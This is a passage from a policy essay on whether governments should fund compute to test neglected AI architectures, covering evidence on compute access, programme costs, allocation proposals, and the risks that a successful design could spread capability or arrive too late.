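*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, the report of an NSF workshop held in May 2024, describes the same habit as a problem. It says that academics had resigned themselves to work that was feasible on their own machines, and that studies needing only paid access to a company's finished model, such as new ways of writing prompts, had come to dominate the academic literature. It lists alternatives to the transformer among the important questions that most academics can't study properly. The workshop's participants were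 AI researchers and supercomputing specialists who stood to gain from more public investment, but their account explains why compute might seem less of an obstacle in a survey than it is.

### What published papers show

Newer studies have compared the hardware used for papers with how well those papers did. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt.

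The typical paper used four GPUs, and the typical project in the survey took about four months. Only 13% of the papers focused on pretraining, and these used significantly more GPUs than the others. Citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with the hardware's total speed. At one conference that publishes its rejections, accepted papers used more hardware on average than rejected ones, but the two groups largely overlapped.

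*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. It measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest setup by the peak speed of each chip. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing power, but received only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If hardware made no difference, they would be expected to receive about 20% of each.

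After adjusting for factors such as topic, year and conference, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentage points higher, which would move an average paper from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Only 39% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and these figures don't measure how long the chips ran. Of 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check with the authors, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported, partly for experiments that the authors left out.

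Both studies suggest that an academic can have a good career without large machines, but they don't show whether large machines would change what academics study. Chen and colleagues compared papers with others on the same topic. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of hardware on citations, but it excludes any effect on the choice of topic, which is what matters for neglected architectures. If four GPUs are enough for a well-cited paper on prompts, a young researcher has little reason to spend two years on an architecture that may not work.

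*Studying People to Study AI*, a 2026 survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, also found limits other than money and compute. Respondents ranked lack of time first among the barriers to research with human participants, followed by funding and access to participants. Such research needs little compute, so the result can't be applied to training models, but a programme that wanted people to test whether a new design was easier to oversee would run into the same barriers.

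### What the demand for machine time shows

Researchers ask for far more public compute than programmes can give them. INCITE accepted 75 of 143 proposals for 2026, compared with 75 of 108 for 2024. The 2026 applicants requested over 141 million node-hours on three machines, or nearly a million per proposal. The University of Maryland's award for alternative architectures was 750,000 node-hours. Isambard-AI has also had too many applicants in every call.

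These totals somewhat overstate the shortage. The time is free, so applicants have little reason to ask for less than they could use, and those who expect their requests to be cut may ask for more. An unsuccessful applicant may also apply again or get time on another machine.

Much of the demand also has nothing to do with new kinds of AI. INCITE's announcement highlights ten of its 2026 projects. Five involve AI, and all five apply it to another field, such as protein design, weather or fusion. The other five are on subjects such as HIV and the gas between galaxies. The queues are evidence that scientists could use more machines, but not that many people are waiting to test neglected architectures. If the government doubled a general programme, most of the extra computing time would probably go to similar projects.

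### Do compute grants change what researchers do?

Several studies have tried to measure the value of public supercomputing. The largest covers XSEDE, the programme through which NSF shared its supercomputers before ACCESS. *Comprehensive Evaluation of XSEDE's Scientific Impact using Semantic Scholar Data* (Wang, von Laszewski and Fox, 2021) compared 12,461 papers by XSEDE users with other papers in the same issue of the same journal. In most of the 231 journals and other outlets, the XSEDE papers were cited more than average.

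In a second comparison, XSEDE papers in computer science had about eight times the average number of citations for their field. That average came from a database of 186 million publications, which probably includes many that hardly anyone reads, so the comparison within journals is fairer. The study was also part of an NSF-funded project to measure XSEDE.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the machine time, because review panels choose groups with good ideas and strong records, and those groups would probably have published well-cited work anyway. To measure that effect, researchers would have to know what the same groups would have done without XSEDE.

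Other evaluations have similar problems. Elizabeth Ball, in *New Report Quantifies Value and Impact of Research at NERSC*, describes a study that ranked the research at a US Department of Energy computing centre among the best of any supercomputer site. The centre commissioned the study, which included interviews with 42 of its top users. *Use of accounting concepts to study research* puts a price on the services XSEDE provided and estimates that XSEDE returned between $1.87 and $3.24 for each dollar spent. This is a reasonable way to check whether the government overpaid, but it does not show whether researchers did anything different with the services.

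HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that researchers at Clemson University divided 212 institutions by whether they had one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. They measured how many publications and doctorates each department produced, given its staff numbers and the test scores of its new graduate students. Chemistry departments with access to such a machine were almost twice as efficient as those without, but the difference in physics was only about 9%. A university that can afford a leading supercomputer can usually afford other good equipment too, so the supercomputer may not explain all of the difference.

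Some designs deal with selection better. A pilot project by XSEDE and the Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan planned to compare teams that used XSEDE with similar teams that didn't. According to the university's *XSEDE/IRIS Pilot Project*, it would match teams by propensity scores, which use a team's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to use XSEDE. Matching can't account for things that nobody recorded, such as an unusually good idea. *Powering Innovation* compares changes over time at universities with and without a computing platform, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between them.

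None of these evaluations isolates the effect of compute on what people choose to study. They measure citations, publications, later funding, efficiency and the value of services. IRIS (2020) also planned to study how supercomputers affected collaboration. These may all be reasonable outcomes to measure for a general programme, but evaluating a programme meant to change the direction of AI research requires finding out whether anyone changed what they study.

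Economics provides some evidence that access to a shared resource can redirect research. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compares researchers who had gained access to confidential US government data with others who hadn't. The comparison was possible because the secure centres where researchers can use the data opened in different places at different times. Access increased the use of the data and helped researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in top journals. It also encouraged people to explore related topics and use similar methods. Compute may redirect research much less, because researchers can use a GPU for whatever they were already doing, whereas a confidential dataset is useful only for certain questions.

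The UK could measure this effect directly, because a partial lottery for Gateway awards gives machine time to some researchers and not others by chance. Evaluators could follow both groups for several years and compare what they study. If a tenth of the losers and a fifth of the winners went on to study new architectures, the evaluators would need about 200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. UKRI would have to keep the details of unsuccessful applicants and share them with the evaluators.

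### Turning an allocation into a result

Researchers who win machine time can still have trouble using it. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, so a job stuck in a queue can delay a paper by months. The 2024 workshop found that many groups preferred their own small clusters because these were always available. Award periods can also be too short. A Gateway award lasts three months, while the typical project in the survey by Hao and colleagues took four.

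Supercomputer centres and AI researchers also work differently. According to the workshop report, centres keep a fixed set of software and upgrade it slowly, while AI researchers want the latest versions and the freedom to alter them. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) adds that some common machine-learning habits are unwelcome on shared supercomputers, which can surprise people used to their own machines. For a small project, learning a new system may take longer than running the experiments.

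The application process can put exploratory research at a disadvantage. Applicants normally have to say what they will do and what they expect to find, but someone with an untried architecture often can't predict either. The first failure may change the whole plan. Workshop participants wanted programmes to approve broad research themes instead of detailed plans. The UK's Gateway route partly meets this need through its light review, but larger awards require a more demanding process.

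Staff may be harder to find than chips. At many universities, graduate students maintain their group's cluster, replacing failed parts and updating software when they could be doing research. Few of them learn how to keep a job running on hundreds of chips, a skill the Maryland group needed to train Huginn.

Whether people or machines cost more depends on the size of the test. At $2 per H100-hour, the series of small models that Ai2 trained for each architecture would cost about $3,000. A matched pair of 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, would cost about $120,000, perhaps as much as employing one engineer for a year. Training each model on 6 trillion tokens would raise the total to over $700,000. Funding for a salary is therefore more useful than a compute allocation in the early stages, but a full-sized comparison needs both.

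Getting both a grant for salaries and computing time has become harder in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a November 2026 article by Gabrielle Allen and Michela Taufer for the Computing Community Consortium, reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A team with a 19% chance of a grant and an independent 52% chance of an INCITE award would have about a 10% chance of getting both. Strong teams have better odds, and many projects don't need INCITE, but each extra competition reduces the number of teams that can start.

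Allen and Taufer point out that writing proposals takes time too, and that universities don't recover the cost of unsuccessful ones. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. The short deadline suited institutions that already had partners and administrative staff. Grants also matter for promotion, so academics may choose subjects that funders already like.

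These advantages help explain why use of the national machines is so concentrated. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the US classification, made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The figures show that opening a programme to everyone doesn't lead to equal use, but not how much of the gap is unfair, since R1 universities also employ many of the people who do this kind of research. Gelles and colleagues warned that use of AI compute could also be unequal, because the people best prepared to use more of it are those who already use a lot.

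Concentrating awards somewhat may be useful for architecture research, because a few groups with experienced engineers are more likely to complete a large comparison than many groups with small awards. But those few groups may also be the most committed to transformers, and a researcher with a more unusual idea may work at a university that has never run a large computing job.

### Can governments build and run these machines?

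Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work on government supercomputers, thinks policy writers badly underestimate the difficulty of building public AI. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt University report proposing that the US government build its own AI industry, from chips and data centres to applications. He calls the workforce the biggest hurdle. Experts can earn far more at companies, and he doubts that money alone would keep them in slow-moving public agencies.

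He also says that government supercomputers are much less resilient than commercial AI machines. He would like to see one of the government's fastest machines fully train a trillion-parameter model, instead of training it for a few steps and publishing a paper. He asks what would happen to a public AI system if Congress failed to pass a budget.

Lockwood's work gives him relevant experience and a stake in the success of private infrastructure. He mainly criticises the idea of a government trying to compete with the whole AI industry. He defends the existing supercomputing programmes at NSF and the Department of Energy, which rely on contractors and technology companies, as successful partnerships. His criticism therefore applies less to a programme that buys a machine and lends out time on it.

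Isambard-AI suggests that governments can build public computing power fairly quickly. The UK announced the investment in November 2023, and the full machine opened about 20 months later. That is slow for AI, because the computing power of newly sold chips would have grown more than fourfold in that time at the recent rate. But people used the machine as soon as they could, and its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, told the University of Bristol that demand had exceeded his centre's expectations.

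Isambard-AI is too small to meet Lockwood's challenge. Training a conventional trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2e26 FLOP, or nearly two years of the whole machine's time. The Maryland group's software trouble on Frontier, another public machine, supports his point about resilience. But the Swiss run for Apertus, also on a public supercomputer, used about 24 times as much compute as one of Ai2's large hybrid runs. Public machines can therefore handle serious tests of new architectures, even if they can't compete with the largest companies.

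Researchers who depend on public supercomputers need them to be reliable. Dima Damen, who leads the Bristol project on human movement, says her students might as well take a holiday when Isambard-AI is down. A long breakdown or a gap in funding would stop their work, and few universities have a second machine they could use instead.

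## How large would a programme for testing alternatives have to be, and could it backfire?

A programme that started with 20 neglected designs and scaled the best two up to about 70 billion parameters would probably cost between $40 million and $130 million at late-2026 prices. Governments can afford that, and existing public machines could do the training. The harder objections are that a successful design might make AI more capable everywhere without making it safer, and that the results might come too late to affect what companies build.

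### An illustrative budget

The budget below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that each stage eliminates most of the designs and that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Stage | Designs | FLOP per design | H100-hours per design | H100-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series of small models | 20 | 1e22 | 7,100 | 143,000 |
| Medium model | 5 | 2e23 | 143,000 | 714,000 |
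| Large model | 2 | 2e24 | 1.4 million | 2.9 million |
| All stages | | | | 3.7 million |

The small stage would be enough to repeat the series that Ai2 trained for each architecture about five times, which leaves room for tuning. The medium stage matches Huginn or Ai2's hybrid in size, and the large stage is about the most that any recent UK award for researchers could cover.

Some runs will fail. The Maryland group needed three attempts to train Huginn, so tripling the total would be prudent. That brings it to about 11 million GPU-hours, or nearly a quarter of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The extra 7.4 million hours have to cover failed runs, tuning, training after pretraining, and the transformers needed for comparison. One matched transformer at each of the two larger sizes would take about 1.6 million hours.

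The two large models account for 77% of the compute and the 20 small series for 4%. Starting with 40 designs would therefore add little to chip costs, though it would need more people.

Chips have become more expensive to rent. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, which implies a price of about $2 an hour at the start of the year. Cost estimates based on $2 an hour are therefore more than a quarter too low at autumn prices.

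Newer chips may not be cheaper to use. A B200 does a little over twice as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B200 price of $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the H100's October price. At Nebius's list prices, a B200 costs only 1.9 times as much as an H100, so which chip is cheaper per operation depends on the seller.

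Staff costs are harder to estimate. Suppose each small design needs one person for a year, each medium design three, and each large design eight. Five central staff, including safety testers, would work for three years. That comes to 66 person-years, or about $13 million at $200,000 per person-year, including overheads. Companies can pay people with these skills far more.

| Assumptions | H100-hours | Compute | Staff | Total |
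|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, at $2.74 an hour | 11.1 million | $31 million | $13 million | $44 million |
| Small and medium stages only | 2.6 million | $7 million | $10 million | $17 million |
| No allowance for failures, tuning or comparisons | 3.7 million | $10 million | $13 million | $23 million |
| Staff at $400,000 a year | 11.1 million | $31 million | $26 million | $57 million |
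| Chips at $4.50 an hour | 11.1 million | $50 million | $13 million | $63 million |
| Chips at 20% of peak speed | 22.3 million | $61 million | $13 million | $74 million |
| The last three changes together | 22.3 million | $100 million | $26 million | $127 million |

New architectures often run slowly until someone writes efficient code for them, so $74 million may be more realistic than the central estimate. Over three years, that is about $25 million a year. For comparison, IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, recommended in August 2026 that Congress give the government's AI standards centre at least $84 million a year.

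Even the largest test, at 2e24 FLOP, would use only about 1/250 of the compute estimated for Grok 4. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 1e26 operations, which is 50 times the compute of the test. The paper also found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If frontier runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the test would be 1/16,000 the size of a frontier run three years later. An interested company would have to run the tests at intermediate sizes itself.

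### Proposals for supplying the compute

Few proposals for public compute were written with architecture tests in mind. In 2022, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that a national fund should also give academics access to finished models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send queries to a model on someone else's computers. Academics often lack the engineers to build large models, and studying finished ones is cheap. The paper estimated that the cost of training Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021, would give every AI doctoral student in the United States about $500, five times what a typical study of bias in a language model needed.

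The $31 million of compute in the central estimate could pay for roughly 310,000 of these small studies at about $100 each. They might reveal problems in models that millions of people already use. But querying a finished transformer, however many times, can't show how a different architecture would have behaved.

Nagar and Eaves want the United States to move from pilots to national buildouts. They argue that scientific knowledge is a public good, since anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Whoever produces it therefore captures little of its value and needs outside support. This argument applies well to architecture tests, especially failed ones, because publishing a failure can save other laboratories from repeating it. But expanding a general programme is an inefficient way to support these tests. If a twentieth of its machine time went to new architectures, the programme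 would need about 220 million GPU-hours, more than four and a half years of Isambard-AI's output, to supply 11 million for them.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposed a research commons in 2026 that would bring academics and companies together with public and philanthropic money. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and accepts that a commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that having less money will push researchers towards architectures and alignment techniques that companies overlook. It may, but scarcity can also make researchers cautious, as it did when BigScience chose a familiar design for BLOOM. Konwinski doesn't give a budget or a rule for choosing projects. The illustrative programme would cost a small fraction of what one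 frontier model costs, so a commons could run it without frontier-scale compute.

*Just Compute*, a proposal on an effective altruism forum, describes a non-profit that would buy chips and lend them to academics and other non-profits. Its author hopes to raise billions of dollars and claims that the purchases would also slow frontier AI by using up scarce chips. A billion dollars would rent about 42,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each, which is 2.5% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. The illustrative programme would occupy about 420 chips over three years. Chipmakers might also respond to the extra demand by making more chips.

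A commenter on the proposal asks why researchers should prefer time on one non-profit's cluster to money they could spend on any cloud, or on something else. The author concedes that running a data centre probably isn't worthwhile. One reply argues for owning chips, and that argument looks stronger after 2026, when a grant fixed in January would have bought about a quarter fewer H100-hours by autumn. A programme could get similar protection against rising prices by signing a long contract for machine time, which would also leave it free to pay engineers.

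### Reserving part of companies' compute

A government could instead require companies to supply the compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that frontier companies use a minimum share of their compute for safety research or donate that share to outside safety non-profits. The share would start at about 5% and might later rise to 25%. Five per cent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 85,000, enough to supply 11 million H100-hours in less than six days.

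Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects involve both. The proposal avoids much of this problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done on the reserved compute. A company that used this compute to improve its own products would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Outside auditors with access to the company's records would decide what it could keep secret.

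In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models where the extra safety compute should come from. At the start, the modelled company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

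In the main case, raising the safety share to 14.8% by reducing service to customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early cuts it to 51% with the same loss of service. The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project. If the starting probability is 25%, early safety research cuts it to 14%.

In Gan's model, capability research is the better source of reserved compute when a company already devotes most of its compute to that research. The threshold is about 64% if the model's other assumptions are unchanged. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and some safety work. The model treats safety research as a single stock of knowledge, so it doesn't show whether any of the reserved compute should go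 to new architectures.

Reserved shares would supply far more compute than an architecture programme needs. But the company would decide what to study or which non-profits to support, and its own researchers would probably study the kind of model it already sells. So a rule would have to set aside some of that compute for other designs.

### Who would choose the designs

Applications for public compute should be judged on more than scientific merit. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, advised the task force that designed NAIRR to consider practicability and responsible practice as well, and to review larger requests more strictly. Under their proposal, researchers requesting little compute would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. Larger projects might need a policy on publishing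 the model, as well as outside audits or red-team exercises, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, also recommended tiered access to British public compute, and identity checks on cloud customers.

Heim and Anderljung suggest setting the tiers at a fraction of the compute used for leading models. This could fail for new architectures. If the strictest review began at 1% of Grok 4's training compute, even the largest test in the illustrative programme would be too small to trigger it. Compute is a reasonable guide to a transformer's abilities because many people have trained transformers at many sizes, but a new design might do more with the same amount. Reviewers would also need to consider the kind of design, particularly whether its reasoning is hidden.

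Sastry, Heim and colleagues (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) suggest that targeted support may work better than wider access for everyone. They draw on differential technological development, the idea of developing technologies that reduce risk before those that increase it. They also call allocation a blunt tool, because it depends on knowing in advance which projects will be beneficial.

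Testing in stages reduces that problem. The first stage takes little compute, so reviewers could admit 20 designs on fairly loose criteria, perhaps with a partial lottery. They would then have much more evidence when choosing the two designs that take most of the compute. Even so, when Ai2 used small models to predict its hybrid's advantage at 1e22 FLOP, the predicted advantage was statistically uncertain. A panel that ranked designs only by how well they predict text would therefore be relying partly on noise.

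A panel could instead promote two designs for how well they scale and three for a stated safety advantage that independent testers had checked. It would need people from several backgrounds, because company engineers know what has already failed but have a stake in the outcome, and academics may favour their own line of research. *Just Compute* proposes letting donors earmark money for particular subjects, which could protect a neglected field but could also let a rich enthusiast keep funding a weak design.

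### How a successful design could backfire

A design that passes every performance test can still make the world less safe. If the programme publishes it, any developer, including those that do little safety work, can use it to build more capable models. New companies might form around it while existing ones keep improving transformers. Regulators and safety researchers would then have to understand two kinds of system, and many of their methods might work on only one.

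The damage would depend on the size of the improvement. Ai2's hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer training tokens, which is like having about 1.5 times as much compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that equals less than four months of growth. The estimated 77-fold gain from the LSTM to the transformer would equal about three years.

The amount of compute spent is a poor guide to this risk. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that safety research using 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. That may be reasonable for ordinary safety research, but a search for new architectures could produce a single discovery, like the transformer, that is worth far more than the compute used to find it.

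In Gan's model, the regulator also benefits most from knowing in advance about spillover, meaning whether safety research also advances capability. In one main comparison, a regulator that must commit to a fixed rule could face a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed one. Knowing about spillover would remove that gap, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The model concerns research inside one company, so the numbers don't carry over to a public programme, but the result suggests that such a programme should measure capability gains at every stage.

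The harm a public test could do depends on what companies would have done without it. If a company would soon have run the same test, as Nvidia did with Mamba, a public programme brings both the benefits and the dangers forward by only a few months. Someone who thinks companies have already tried most academic ideas should therefore expect the programme to do little harm as well as little good. It would do the most good or harm if it found a powerful design that companies would otherwise have ignored for years.

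Designs that are safer but more expensive to run carry the least risk of this kind, because nobody would adopt them to gain capability. Sparse transformers, which need at least a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones, are a clear example.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A programme could release its models gradually. Heim and Anderljung suggest giving a few dozen researchers access first and paying them for any flaws they find. The public could then use the model through an API, with monitoring and filters against misuse. Sastry and colleagues discuss publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, only once more capable models exist.

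These measures protect a trained model but do little to contain an architecture. Another developer needs only a good description of the design to train its own version. Once a recipe is public, adapting an existing model may also take little compute. One looped conversion that followed Huginn took about 400 H100-hours. To limit the spread of a design, the programme would have to withhold the description and the training code as well as the weights. Other scientists then couldn't repeat the test or check whether the transformer in the comparison had been tuned fairly.

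Safety tests between stages do less harm to science. Independent testers would compare each promoted design with a transformer of similar ability, and a bad result could stop the design before it was scaled up further. The tests need little computing time compared with training, but they might delay a team by some months, and inventors would have to show unfinished work to outsiders. If the panel stopped a design because it was capable and hard to oversee, it would have to decide whether to disclose that reason. Another laboratory might build the same design unaware of the danger if the panel kept quiet, but less careful developers would learn from an explanation that the design works.

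Restricting the research to vetted people offers stronger protection but has much greater drawbacks. Doctoral students and academics seeking promotion need publications, and a secret result can't persuade companies outside the restricted group. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that openness about AI research helps outsiders work on alignment and security, and notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training recipe in 2020. Secrecy would also conflict with EuroHPC's publication rule for companies.

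The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some of the code they run on compute reserved for safety research, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. In a programme for testing architectures, that code is the main result. Openness also discourages companies from using reserved compute for capability research, because competitors would share the gains. It would encourage such research in a public programme, which exists to share its findings.

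A narrower rule might keep most of the scientific value. The programme could publish its test methods, comparison transformers and every failed design. It would delay publishing the details of a successful design only if that design greatly increased capability and did badly on safety tests. Most designs would probably fail or bring modest gains, so most of the work would stay open. The panel would have to write the rule before it saw any results, because inventors and sponsors would press for an exception once a design looked valuable.

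### Would the results come in time?

Public programmes can take years to start. The NAIRR pilot opened about three years after Congress passed the law behind it, and even Isambard-AI took 20 months from announcement to full opening. California's planned public cluster, CalCompute, was at an earlier stage in August 2025, when Nagar and Eaves described a bill that would only set up a commission to study it.

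A programme that used an existing machine could move faster. Suppose it took six months to run a call for proposals, six to train the small models, nine for the medium ones and twelve for the large ones, including safety tests. If it began in January 2027, the results from the small models would arrive at the end of that year and the last results in autumn 2029. If the government had to build a machine first, and did so as quickly as the UK built Isambard-AI, the programme would finish in 2031.

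AI companies may have changed their methods a good deal by then. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, predicts that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will make human software engineers unnecessary at these companies. If the early dates are right, the large tests would finish after companies had begun to redesign their systems with little human help.

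Those forecasts could easily be wrong, and company leaders have reasons to sound confident, but some evidence supports the forecasts. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. But as of August 2026, independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in the growth of AI capabilities. Automating many research tasks may not speed up research much if experiments still have to wait for chips.

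Automation could help academics too. A group that can rent a strong coding model may need fewer engineers to write fast software for an unusual architecture, which would reduce one of transformers' main advantages. Companies would still get better models first and have far more chips for experiments. They might soon search through thousands of efficient designs, leaving few for a public programme to discover. They would have less reason to search for designs that are easier to oversee, so the timing objection is weaker for a programme that focuses on those.

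### If progress slows or stalls

Tested alternatives would be more useful if governments slowed AI development. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the nonprofit AI Futures Project called that same month for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. A delay that long would leave time to repeat the tests and build much larger versions of the successful designs.

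A slowdown in one country would help less than an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades of extra time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so US rules alone might provide only that much.

Regulation could also give companies a reason to use the results. One of the project's proposals would limit the risk that each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors. A company close to its limit might accept an architecture that was ten times less efficient if it was clearly safer. Assessors would need evidence that it was safer, which the illustrative programme would take nearly three years to produce. Governments would therefore have to start the tests well before the limit came into force.

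Progress might slow even without regulation. IFP notes that companies could run short of useful data, or gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Companies would then have strong commercial reasons to look for alternatives and could pay for the tests themselves. A public programme could still help by having safety results ready before they chose, because a company whose models had stopped improving would be under pressure to take whichever design performed best.

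An efficient new architecture could also undermine a slowdown. A limit on compute holds back a capability only while reaching it takes more compute than the limit allows, and Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms reduce the compute needed over time. The AI Futures Project adds that if an international agreement collapsed, the chips it had kept out of capability research could allow very rapid progress. A published design that made better use of those chips would increase the danger. The case for withholding a highly efficient design would therefore be strongest during a slowdown, even though that is also when publishing designs chosen for safety would be most useful.
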